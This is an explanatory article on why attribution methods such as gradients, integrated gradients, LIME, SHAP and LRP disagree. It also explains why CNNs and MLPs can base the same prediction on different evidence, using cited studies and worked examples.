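On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Methods that measure slopes agreed consistently less with methods that measure contributions, as one would expect from the investor example. These results are averages, and agreement varied a lot between individual cases. For the MLP on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, meaning that one explanation tended to reverse the other's ranking of the features.

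The methods disagreed at least as much about the MLPs as about the logistic regressions. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to explain, which gives methods more ways to go wrong. The number of features seems to matter less. When they added tables with 54 and 128 features, disagreement did not change drastically, although on the largest table LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much less with the other methods.

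Agreement was lower for text than for tables, and for images it depended on what counted as a feature.

| Data and features | Methods compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| News, words | LIME with the other five | Average rank correlation 0.27 |
| News, words | Kernel SHAP with the other five | Average rank correlation 0.11 |
| News, words | Gradient and gradient times input | Top-11 overlap 0.61 |
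| Photographs, regions | LIME and Kernel SHAP | Rank correlation 0.90 |
| Photographs, pixels | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation 0.001 |

### What the figures measure

The most quoted of these figures, 84%, is the share of interviewees who had often encountered disagreements between methods. None of the figures is the share of predictions on which methods disagree. Calculating that share would require a threshold for disagreement, and the result would depend heavily on the measure used.

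Suppose two rankings of seven features are identical except that the second moves the fifth feature up to first place. The top-5 overlap is 1, because the same five features are on top. The rank correlation is 0.64. Rank agreement is zero, because all five top features have changed position. Krishna and colleagues count a disagreement as non-trivial below 0.75 on the agreement measures or below 0.5 on rank correlation, so of these three measures, only rank agreement shows a non-trivial disagreement.

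The measures also differ in how high random rankings would score. Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so the top-5 overlap on COMPAS can't fall below 0.6, and two random rankings would average 0.71. The fairly high overlap on COMPAS is therefore weak evidence that the methods agree. On the news sentences, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but this can still be above chance, because the sentences average about 44 words and random rankings of 44 words would score about 0.02.

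A more basic objection is that many of the compared methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative only if both methods share a baseline, a path from it, a way of altering the input and a way of scoring an input with missing features. They say it would be strange if plain gradients and Kernel SHAP agreed, since that pair doesn't meet this condition. This makes the results on tabular data much less surprising. The disagreement can still do harm, because someone who receives only one of the explanations may not know what it measures.

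The contrast between regions and pixels is harder to interpret because the methods changed along with the features, so coarser features may not be the only reason for the agreement on regions. LIME and Kernel SHAP work similarly and should give similar results, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad measure different quantities. But that difference can't explain all of the disagreement on pixels, because Krishna and colleagues found similarly strong disagreement there between the other pairs of gradient methods, including pairs that had agreed on tables. Rank correlation over all the pixels of a photograph also gives the order of thousands of barely relevant pixels as much weight as the order of the important ones.

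### Comparing methods at the same layer

Some heatmaps differ because the methods explain different amounts of the network. Grad-CAM, for example, stops at the last convolutional layer, while integrated gradients goes back to the pixels. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) compares methods at the same depth by treating everything before a chosen layer as preprocessing and using each method to attribute the output to that layer's activations.

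Their test images were grids of four photographs of different classes. The CNN had classified each photograph, shown alone, with at least 99% confidence. The localization score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the photograph of the class in question. A perfect score is 1, and spreading the attribution evenly gives 0.25. When applied to the input pixels, integrated gradients and gradient times input scored little better than 0.25. At the last convolutional layer, they did about as well as Grad-CAM, which itself did poorly at early layers. The same researchers extended the tests from two CNNs to seven in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) and found the same pattern.

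Some differences between methods remained. RISE, which hides random parts of the image, still localized poorly for about half of the images at the last layer, and plain gradients were still noisy. The results for layer-wise relevance propagation depended on a setting called γ, which controls how much extra weight positive contributions get. The method localized poorly at the pixels when γ was 0.01 or below, and well when γ was 0.25, a common choice.

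Blurring also made methods agree more. Rao and colleagues blurred the pixel-level heatmaps from integrated gradients and compared their localization scores with Grad-CAM's across many grids. Blurring raised the rank correlation between the two sets of scores from 0.30 to 0.78 on a CNN called VGG19, and from 0.16 to 0.48 on ResNet152. A higher correlation means the two methods tend to succeed and fail on the same images, a weaker kind of agreement than ranking the pixels of one image in the same order.

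For gradient times input, blurring improved localization much less on ResNet152 (from 0.10 to at most 0.18). Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalization, which ResNet152 has and their VGG19 lacked. When they tested a VGG19 with batch normalization, blurring did not systematically improve localization either. Agreement between two methods can therefore depend on a network design choice that has little to do with the task.

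Methods with similar localization scores can still differ in an important way. In another test, Rao and colleagues cut the connections between the four photographs so that only one could affect the score being explained, and put a second photograph of the same class in the opposite corner. Integrated gradients and gradient times input assigned no importance to the disconnected photographs. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the class, the same error it made with the blocked strip in VGG-16.

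This affects comparisons like the greyhound one, where Grad-CAM worked from a late layer and the other methods from the pixels. Part of the contrast between a smooth blob and a cloud of dots comes from that difference in depth. The difference does not lower the rates that Krishna and colleagues measured, because they did not test Grad-CAM and ran all their gradient methods on the input features.

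### When the true effects are known

Measures of agreement can't show which explanation is better. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, simulated data from formulas they had chosen, so they knew the effect of every feature. They trained fully connected networks on the data and compared the attributions with the known effects. The results depended partly on steps analysts take before training and seldom mention alongside an explanation.

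One of these steps is scaling. Suppose a model predicts x₁ + x₂, where x₁ averages 10, x₂ averages 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. For the case (10.5, 2), gradient times input gives attributions of 10.5 and 2, so x₁ looks more important. If the analyst first subtracts the averages, as is common, the attributions become 0.5 and 2, and x₂ looks more important. The prediction is the same, but subtracting the averages has moved the method's implicit baseline from zero to the average case.

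Encoding, the way an analyst turns categories into numbers, has a similar effect. Suppose a model adds 2 to a health risk score for smokers. With smokers coded as 1 and non-smokers as 0, gradient times input gives smoking a score of 2 for a smoker and 0 for a non-smoker. If the codes are reversed, an equivalent model starts 2 points higher and subtracts 2 for non-smokers, so smoking gets a score of 0 for the smoker and -2 for the non-smoker. A smoker who asked whether smoking had raised her risk score would get a different answer depending on the coding.

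Koenen and Wright also trace the inconsistent results of ranking measures to baselines. In the model 3x₁ + x₂, where both features average zero, x₁ has the larger effect. But for the case (0.1, 1), x₁ contributes only 0.3 relative to the average, while x₂ contributes 1. The gradient therefore ranks x₁ first, and integrated gradients from the average ranks x₂ first. Integrated gradients describes this case correctly but fails a test that requires the feature with the larger effect to rank first, while the gradient fails if the test uses the larger contribution instead. Both methods pass both tests on other cases, such as (1, 1), so the results also depend on the case.

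These simulations involved only fully connected networks and effects that add up, so they can't show how much disagreement comes from interactions. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad (2026) divide the features into groups, such as patches of pixels, and prove that interactions between the groups cause the disagreements among the explanation methods they study. Without such interactions, a single explanation is optimal on all their measures of faithfulness. This may help explain the high agreement on image regions, since interacting pixels are often in the same region. But the result can't apply to every pair of methods, because the investor's linear model has no interactions and its slopes and contributions still rank the two investments differently.

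### Measurements from 2026

*Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) found a correlation of at least 0.96 between integrated gradients and gradient times input in all the networks it compared. Plain gradients had a near-zero or slightly negative correlation with both, falling as low as -0.35 with integrated gradients. Krishna and colleagues found the same division on tabular data, in a much simpler kind of network.

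Methods from different families can also agree moderately. Bitew, Almaw and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation*, applied Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP to a group of six CNNs that identify malaria parasites in blood samples. The average rank correlation between the heatmaps was 0.52. When they compared the most highlighted quarter of each heatmap, the area two heatmaps shared was on average 0.58 of the total area they covered, compared with about 0.14 for two random quarters. The images were close crops around a single parasite or blood cell, which leave methods less room to differ than a street photograph would.

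*Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (2026) compared five methods, including DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LIME, on three large networks trained on DNA, and found low agreement among the methods. The result was not due to any one network or any one of the five DNA-binding proteins tested. The division into families also appears in a related field, where methods attribute a language model's behaviour to its training examples instead of its input. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared twelve such methods from four families and found high agreement within families but not across them.

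These studies use different data and measures, so they can't establish a trend, but they show no sign that disagreement has declined since 2022. There is little reason to expect one, because the methods have mostly stayed the same.

### How people choose

When explanations conflict, people tend to rely on reputation, habit and intuition. Krishna and colleagues showed 13 academics and 12 people working in industry pairs of conflicting explanations of an MLP's predictions on COMPAS. In 68% of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked examples with strong disagreement, so this is not an estimate of how common disagreement is.

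Participants who saw a disagreement could rely on either explanation or answer "it depends", and they answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. They chose Kernel SHAP most often, in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input least often, in 7.0%. Their three main reasons were the method's theory or how recent it was (33%), how well the explanation matched their intuition (32%), and the belief that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data (23%). Of these, only the match with intuition concerns the explanation itself, and it is a judgement of whether the explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model.

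Krishna and colleagues also asked people about their everyday work, and 14 of the 19 who answered had encountered disagreements. Seven of the 14 chose between methods by personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite or the one with the best software documentation. Five had no clear way to choose, and two suggested using a measure of faithfulness. The often-repeated finding that 86% of practitioners use ad hoc rules or are unsure is therefore based on 12 of these 14 people.

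A newer survey, reported in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), had similar results. Asked for their main reasons for choosing a method, 52.9% of practitioners cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47.1% cited popularity and 29.4% cited rigorous research. To check explanations, 44.1% compared them with expert knowledge and 35.3% used quantitative measures, while 23.5% either assumed the explanations were faithful or did not evaluate faithfulness. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), only 4 of the 15 language-processing experts interviewed said that their methods met their goals.

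People don't always prefer the explanation method that helps them most. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024), participants tried to predict the decisions of a program that detects AI-written text, both before and after seeing explanations. They rated LIME as the most useful method, but those who saw its explanations became 13% less accurate. SHAP produced the largest improvement, though it was small enough to be due to chance.

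Showing people several explanations doesn't resolve the disagreement either. *More Questions than Answers?* (2024) describes a security tool whose developers gave analysts both SHAP and LIME, hoping to make the explanations more robust. The analysts were confused because SHAP sometimes marked a piece of code as strong evidence for a classification while LIME marked the same piece as strong evidence against it.

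The few practitioners who would use a measure of faithfulness have to choose among measures that also disagree. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, found that five such measures ranked the methods similarly, while two others showed no correlation with the rest. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared eleven methods on eight image networks and found no significant difference between the methods on one faithfulness measure (p = 0.57). The measures that clearly separated the methods assessed other qualities, such as how concentrated a heatmap was or how stable it remained when the image changed slightly.

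## Why can a CNN and an MLP reach the same prediction from different evidence?

The disagreements so far were between methods applied to the same network. When one method gives different scores for a CNN and an MLP, the networks may be computing different functions that agree on all the available data. But a CNN and an MLP can also be the same function written in two ways, and some methods give different scores even then.

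### A convolution as a matrix

Take an image that consists of one row of four pixels, and a filter with the weights -1 and 1. At each position the filter subtracts a pixel from its right-hand neighbour, so its output is positive where the image gets brighter from left to right. The filter fits into three positions, which gives a layer of three units with these weights:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
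| Unit 1 | -1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | -1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0 | -1 | 1 |

This is also a layer of an MLP. In an MLP the twelve numbers could be anything, but the convolution requires six of them to be zero, because each unit covers only two pixels, and the other six to repeat the filter's two weights. Every convolutional layer can be rewritten as an MLP layer in this way. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) points out that MLPs can therefore express every function that CNNs can, and many others.

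Suppose the network applies a ReLU to each unit and adds up the results. For the pixels (1, 3, 2, 1), the units receive 2, -1 and -1, so the output is 2. The gradient is (-1, 1, 0, 0) in both notations, and gradient times input is (-1, 3, 0, 0). Occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients also give the same result in both notations, because they depend only on the function. This property is called implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that explanations should have it because several sets of weights often produce the same function, and chance can decide which set training reaches.

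LRP gives the same scores whether a layer is written as a convolution or as a fully connected layer with zero weights, provided the analyst uses the same proportional rule for both. This is because a weight of zero passes on no relevance. Composite rules can make the scores differ because they depend on the type of layer. Some composites also use a special rule for the first layer. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), for example, applies one that smooths the heatmap. A simple smoothing rule spreads each unit's relevance evenly over its inputs.

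| Rule for the first layer | Written as a convolution | Written as an MLP layer |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta if convolutional, z-rule if fully connected | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (-1, 3, 0, 0) |
| Spread evenly over the unit's inputs | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

In the second row, the same network has a sharp heatmap when written as a CNN and a diffuse one when written as an MLP. The MLP heatmap gives half the credit to two pixels that have no connection to the only active unit.

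Even a single rule for all layers doesn't guarantee invariance. These two networks, for example, give the same output for every input:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) - 1 - ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ - 1) - ReLU(x₂))

At (3, 1), both networks output 1. With a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT gives (1.5, -0.5) for the first network and (2, -1) for the second, while integrated gradients gives (1.5, -0.5) for both. Sundararajan and colleagues trace the difference to the chain rule of calculus, by which the slopes of successive steps multiply to the slope of the whole calculation, however one divides it into steps. DeepLIFT and LRP use finite changes instead of slopes, and the rule does not hold for these in general. It does hold for a chain of units with one input each, because the intermediate changes cancel, but it can fail when a unit has several inputs and the method has to divide the unit's change among them.

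The errors can be large. The function ReLU(x₁) stays the same if one adds ReLU(100x₂) and then subtracts it. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the alpha-beta rule with its default values ignores the subtraction and assigns x₂ about 99% of the relevance, although x₂ has no effect on the output. Rao and colleagues describe a general construction of this kind for image classifiers, which leaves the network's function unchanged but moves nearly all the relevance to parts of the image that have no connection to the output.

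Ordinary networks contain milder redundancies, such as a convolution followed by batch normalization. Both steps are linear after training, so one layer can replace them. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) recommends merging them before applying LRP, a step called canonization. This removes the redundancies that the analyst knows about, but the analyst still has to choose an LRP rule for each layer. The same paper found that this choice can strongly affect measures of explanation quality.

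### What the data leave open

Separately trained networks rarely compute the same function, even if they agree on every example. Consider again the two thermometers that always show the same reading, so that x₁ = x₂ in all the data. Three models predict the temperature from them. At a reading of 20 degrees, they give these results:

| Model | Output | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
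| x₁ | 20 | (1, 0) | (20, 0) |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 20 | (0.5, 0.5) | (10, 10) |
| 11x₁ - 10x₂ | 20 | (11, -10) | (220, -200) |

The models have the same training and test error, and they would agree on any further examples of the same kind, because adding a multiple of x₁ - x₂, which is always zero, doesn't change a model's predictions. Nothing in the data counts against the third model, even though it looks absurd and would fail badly if one thermometer drifted by a degree.

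The attributions in the table are all correct. Each describes how its model would respond to readings that never occur, such as 21 degrees on the left and 20 on the right. One way to avoid the disagreement is to use only inputs that do occur, as the version of SHAP that infers missing readings does. But that version splits the credit equally for all three models, so it can't show that the first one ignores the right thermometer.

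Two classifiers can make the same predictions on photographs or scans while relying on different pixels, because pixels are highly correlated and most combinations of pixel values never occur. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that if the data occupy only a small share of the possible directions, then for any classifier there is another that agrees with it on all the data and has almost any gradient one chooses.

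In many sets of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black, or zero, in every image. Training changes each first-layer weight in an MLP in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights of an always-black pixel keep their random starting values unless the training procedure also shrinks all weights. The gradient at that pixel therefore depends partly on those random values. Gradient times input doesn't show this, because the pixel's value is zero. In a CNN, the same weights cover the corner and the centre, where there are strokes to learn from, so the network's response to a stroke in the corner isn't random.

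Even without correlated inputs, two models can agree on infinitely many inputs and still have very different gradients, as Srinivas points out in the essay *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*. For example, x and x + 0.01 sin(200πx) are equal whenever x is a multiple of 0.01, and they never differ by more than 0.01. But at those multiples, the first has a slope of 1 and the second a slope of about 7.28. Averaging the gradients helps here, and integrated gradients from 0 to 1 gives both functions a score of 1. Averaging doesn't help with the thermometers, because those three models have constant slopes.

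### The same probabilities from different logits

A classifier is usually trained and judged by its probabilities, while attribution methods often explain a logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that the probabilities don't determine the logits' gradients. The probability of class i is

exp(zᵢ)/(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + ...)

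where z₁, z₂ and so on are the logits. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the top and the bottom of this fraction by exp(g(x)), so it leaves every probability unchanged. But it adds the gradient of g to the gradient of every logit, and g can be any function at all.

Suppose a network's logit for "cat" is 2x₁ and its logit for "dog" is x₁. At (1, 1) the logits are 2 and 1, and the probability of a cat is 73%. Adding 5x₂ to both logits raises them to 7 and 6 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, at this input and every other. The gradient of the cat logit changes from (2, 0) to (2, 5), so x₂ now looks more important than x₁, although x₂ can't affect either probability. The gradient of the cat probability is about (0.2, 0) in both cases.

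*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19. After the alteration, the heatmaps computed from logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever class the network predicted, while those computed from probabilities did not change.

Whether the gradient violates implementation invariance here depends on what counts as the network's output. The original and altered networks compute different logits, so different explanations of the logits are legitimate. But they are the same classifier, and many readers take a heatmap to explain the classification. A CNN and an MLP could give identical probabilities for every possible image and still have different heatmaps, which would mislead these readers. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for any shift. The shift in a trained network therefore comes from the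 architecture, the starting weights and any penalty on large weights. Explaining the difference between two logits avoids the problem, because the shift cancels. Explaining the probability also avoids it, but brings back the problem of saturation.

If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that those of ordinary networks often outline the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. To test this, they trained an image classifier with an added term that brings this implicit model closer to the data. The gradients became more structured and did better as explanations, but accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. A change in the opposite direction made the gradients worse. If they are right, a clear heatmap may show what is typical of cats instead of what made the network choose "cat" over "dog".

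Another explanation involves robustness. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) proves that a model's gradients point along the directions in which real images vary exactly when the model is insensitive to changes in other directions. This insensitivity would also remove much of the freedom described above. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) found that existing models' gradients align only imperfectly with the directions in which real images vary, so we can't assume this alignment in either a CNN or an MLP.

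### What favours one solution over another

The data don't determine which of these functions a network learns, so the result depends on the network's inductive bias. Small patches make patterns of neighbouring pixels easier for a CNN to learn than patterns of scattered ones, and shared weights let it detect a feature everywhere once it has learned to detect it in one place. Many CNNs also use pooling, which replaces the outputs at several positions with their maximum or average and so discards some information about where a feature was.

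Weight sharing and pooling together can fully determine which model a network learns. For example, if a linear CNN applies one filter at every position, wrapping around at the edges, and then averages the results, its output is a multiple of the average input, whatever the filter. Of the three thermometer models, this network can learn only (x₁ + x₂)/2.

An MLP has no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels, so any such preference has to come from the images. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way, and the MLP's starting weights to match, leaves training unchanged and rearranges the heatmaps' pixels in the same way. Because the starting weights are usually drawn at random in the same way for every pixel, the MLP does just as well on average with scrambled images as with intact ones. The lack of a built-in preference may contribute to the grainy heatmaps of the MLP that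 dated temperature maps, but the experiment didn't separate this cause from others.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that learning can be very difficult for a network that doesn't use the order of its inputs. Their inputs are strings of bits, each -1 or 1, and the label depends on a few consecutive bits. For example, there are 991 ways to choose 10 consecutive bits from 1,000, but about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose any 10. A CNN whose filters cover 10 bits only has to find the right window, while an MLP's structure doesn't distinguish 10 neighbouring bits from 10 scattered ones.

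They show that a CNN with one hidden layer can learn these patterns with a manageable number of units and training steps. On one of the tasks, an MLP can't unless it is enormous. In this task, the label is the product of the random relevant bits, and from almost every starting point the MLP's gradient is too close to zero for it to learn. The task is extreme because knowing some of the relevant bits is useless without the rest, whereas part of an object in a photograph is usually informative by itself. The size of the gap may therefore not carry over to photographs.

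The same study compares CNNs with locally connected networks, which have small patches but separate weights at each position. These learn the patterns as well as CNNs do, so locality is enough here. But the relevant bits are always in the same place, so weight sharing can't help.

Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, isolate the effect of weight sharing. They trained a CNN and a locally connected network to imitate a fixed CNN, using a new random input at every step. If the inputs at different positions are uncorrelated, the two networks pass through the same sequence of functions, but the locally connected network takes longer by a factor exactly equal to the number of positions. With four positions, it needs four times as much data because it has to learn four filters separately, while the CNN applies one shared filter at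 all four positions in every example.

An inductive bias can therefore affect how much data a network needs without affecting the function it finally learns. In such cases, more data should bring the explanations closer together. More data would not help in the thermometer case, because the new examples would be just as ambiguous. Mori and Weber also found that correlations between positions, which are strong in natural images, reduce the advantage of weight sharing. When they tuned each network's learning rate, the locally connected network had lower error than the CNN early in training but higher error later.

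Researchers disagree about which of the two properties matters more, partly because they study different effects. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) examines how the need for stable training steers a network towards simpler functions. It concludes that small patches are the only architectural feature a CNN needs for this effect, and that weight sharing and pooling determine only whether it applies to all positions jointly or to each one separately.

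By contrast, Aiudi, Pacelli and colleagues (2023), in *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning*, find an effect that requires weight sharing. In their theory, a network with one hidden layer makes predictions by measuring how similar a new image is to each training image. Training an MLP only multiplies all the similarities by one number. Training a CNN can change how much each pair of patches counts towards the similarity, so the CNN can learn to ignore uninformative parts of the image. A locally connected network, which doesn't share weights, can't do this. The result would explain why a CNN's evidence is more selective, but it assumes very wide networks and an idealised form of training. Aiudi and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may give MLPs other ways to learn features.

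These biases are preferences rather than limits on what a network can learn. The CNNs in *Teaching deep networks to see shape* could learn to classify images by shape, but didn't when colour or texture was enough to get the right answer. Similarly, Mori and Weber cite earlier work in which MLPs developed localized filters from the statistics of their inputs.

### A case with an exact answer

The effect of architecture can be calculated for networks without ReLUs. Such a network is linear however many layers it has, so its output is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ... for some list of overall weights β. A linear MLP can produce any such list, and so can a linear CNN if its filters are as wide as the input, so the two architectures can represent exactly the same functions. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves that gradient descent nevertheless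 learns different overall weights in the two architectures.

Their theorem concerns the classification of examples into two classes that a linear function can separate. Among all the β that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, training leads, up to a scale factor, to

- the β with the smallest sum of squares, β₁² + β₂² + ..., in an MLP of any depth;
- the β with the smallest sum of absolute Fourier coefficients, in a CNN with one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer.

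Fourier coefficients describe a list of numbers as a sum of waves. A list of two numbers, β₁ and β₂, is a sum of only two waves, one constant and one alternating. The waves' coefficients are β₁ + β₂ and β₁ - β₂, apart from a constant factor.

Suppose there is a single training example, x = (2, 1), in the positive class. All solutions that give it a score of exactly 1 satisfy 2β₁ + β₂ = 1. For the MLP, the smallest sum of squares is at the point on this line closest to the origin, which lies in the direction of x, so β = (2, 1)/5 = (0.4, 0.2).

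For the CNN, if s = β₁ + β₂ and d = β₁ - β₂, the condition becomes 1.5s + 0.5d = 1 and the quantity to minimise is |s| + |d|. A unit of s contributes three times as much to the score as a unit of d, so the minimum is at s = 2/3 and d = 0, which gives β = (1/3, 1/3).

| Weights | Score for (2, 1) | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute coefficients | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2), the MLP | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | (0.8, 0.2) |
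| (1/3, 1/3), the CNN | 1 | 0.22 | 0.67 | (0.67, 0.33) |
| (0.5, 0), neither | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | (1, 0) |

The last column gives each weight times its input. With a baseline of zero, the methods that measure contributions all return these numbers, as in the investor example, so the choice of method can't explain why the two networks' attributions differ. x₁ accounts for 80% of the MLP's score and 67% of the CNN's, and both attributions are right. The networks themselves differ, since for the input (1, 2) the MLP's score is 0.8 and the CNN's is 1.

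The two networks can differ much more in their gradients than in their contributions. If the training example is (2, 0.1), the MLP gives the second input a twentieth of the first one's weight, while the CNN gives them equal weights. The MLP's β is a copy of the example, so a faint pixel gets a small weight, whereas the CNN's β is a single wave that covers the whole input, including the faint pixels.

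The CNN and the MLP can use different evidence because they build β differently. In this setting, gradient descent tends towards solutions in which the sum of the squares of all the network's weights is small. In the CNN, each Fourier coefficient of β is the product of one coefficient from the filter and one from the final layer. For a product of size c, the sum of the squares of the two factors is smallest when both have size √c, which gives 2c. The smallest total for a given β is therefore proportional to the sum of the absolute values of its Fourier coefficients, so the CNN tends towards a β made of few waves. In an MLP, the smallest total depends only on the length of β, not its direction. Adding layers strengthens the CNN's tendency towards few waves but doesn't change the MLP's tendency.

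In *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020) ran a mirrored version of this example, with x = (1, 2) and a target output of 1. The predicted weights were (0.2, 0.4) for the MLP and (0.33, 0.33) for the CNN. Training ended close to these values when the starting weights were very small. With larger starting weights, the result depended more on where training started.

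They also ran a classification task, where in theory the starting point shouldn't matter in the end. It still mattered after two million steps, because the theorem describes what happens as the error approaches zero, and training had stopped before then. Real training stops much sooner. So even for linear networks, the theorem is more useful for showing that architecture can change the evidence a network uses than for predicting a particular network's weights.

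### From linear to deep networks

Unlike the CNNs in the theorem, practical CNNs have ReLUs, many filters per layer, several outputs, and filters much narrower than the image. Gunasekar and colleagues expect such networks to have a related bias, though not exactly the same one. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes linear networks as a first step towards understanding deep nonlinear ones.

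Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, tested how far the theory holds. They trained MLPs and CNNs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured which waves made up the networks' input-output weights. CNNs with filters as wide as the image used fewer waves than MLPs, as the theorem predicts. The same was true of the nonlinear networks.

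In a second experiment, they hid an extra clue in every image. Each class had its own faint pattern made of a small selection of waves, which was present in the test images too. A network that favours solutions with few waves should find it easily. These are the accuracies of the nonlinear networks, with the sparser of two versions of the clue:

| Network | Without the clue | With the clue |
|---|---|---|
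| MLP | 48.5% | 54.9% |
| CNN, filters as wide as the image | 52.4% | 87.2% |
| CNN, small filters | 56.7% | 97.8% |

The clue was equally available to all three networks, but the MLP made little use of it. When all three label an image correctly, a faithful explanation of the CNN's prediction should therefore often differ from a faithful explanation of the MLP's. This experiment supports the theory better than the measurements of waves do, because it tests what the networks can use. The evidence is still indirect, since the researchers built the clue to suit the predicted bias, and photographs may contain few clues of that kind.

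Small filters also shifted the networks' weights towards high frequencies, meaning fine detail that alternates over a few pixels. The original theorem doesn't cover this effect. A narrow filter can't respond to only one frequency, just as a very short sound can't have a precise pitch. The theorem predicts that a CNN will use few waves, but which ones depends on the data and the width of the filters. Real CNNs therefore don't necessarily rely on smooth evidence, even though the CNN in the example with two inputs relied mainly on the constant wave.

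Locally connected networks did not show the same shift, which suggests that it requires weight sharing as well as small filters. *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the study, attributes the shift to the two properties together. The shift was also absent on handwritten digits, where fine detail carries no useful information, so you can't tell from the architecture alone what evidence a CNN will use. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis on the theory of deep learning, says that why CNNs outperform MLPs is still not fully understood. No theorem yet predicts how much the heatmaps of two trained networks will differ.

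## What do experiments find when architectures are compared?

Only experiments can show how much the heatmaps of a trained CNN and a trained MLP differ. Bommer and colleagues compare the two architectures directly in their temperature-map study, which also appeared in a journal version in 2024. Other experiments compare different kinds of CNN, or CNNs with newer designs, which helps separate the effect of architecture from other differences between networks.

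### An MLP and a CNN that date temperature maps

The maps came from a climate model that simulated the years 1920 to 2080 forty times, giving 6,440 annual maps. The simulations differ only in the state of the atmosphere at the start, so each year has forty versions with different weather but the same outside influences on the climate. Bommer and colleagues kept eight of the simulations for testing. Both networks estimate the probability of each decade, and an average of the decades weighted by those probabilities gives the predicted year. The typical error was 5.1 years for the MLP and 4.5 years for the CNN. The researchers considered these errors close enough to rule out accuracy as the reason for any difference in the explanations' scores.

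They applied nine attribution methods to both networks. Four measure slopes: the gradient, SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad (which adds noise to the network's weights instead of the input) and FusionGrad (which adds noise to both). The other five measure contributions: gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP with the z-rule, LRP with the alpha-beta rule, and DeepSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by working backwards through the layers as DeepLIFT does. They also applied LRP's composite rule to the CNN. In this MLP, that rule reduces to the z-rule.

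Bommer and colleagues then scored the explanations on five properties. They rescaled each score so that a deliberately uninformative explanation, usually random numbers, gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. For example, if random numbers score 0.33 on a measure whose best value is 1, a method that scores 0.6 gets a rescaled score of (0.6 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.40.

| Property | What the score measures | MLP and CNN compared |
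|---|---|---|
| Robustness | How little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly | Higher overall for the MLP; large differences between methods on the CNN |
| Faithfulness | Whether altering the highest-scoring pixels changes the prediction | Similar; most contribution methods did better on both |
| Complexity | Whether a few pixels hold most of the relevance | Depended on the network |
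| Localization | Whether the highest-scoring pixels lie in a region chosen beforehand | Low for both, but different methods did best |
| Randomization | Whether the explanation changes when noise disturbs the network's weights | Similar; slope methods did better on both |

The architecture affected how the methods ranked. LRP with the alpha-beta rule had the best localization score on the MLP but the second-worst on the CNN, where FusionGrad came first. DeepSHAP was fairly faithful on the MLP but less so on the CNN. A method that does well on one architecture therefore may not do well on another. Bommer and colleagues attribute the differences in complexity and localization to what the networks learned. The CNN's relevance is more clustered, which affects any score that depends on how relevance spreads over the map.

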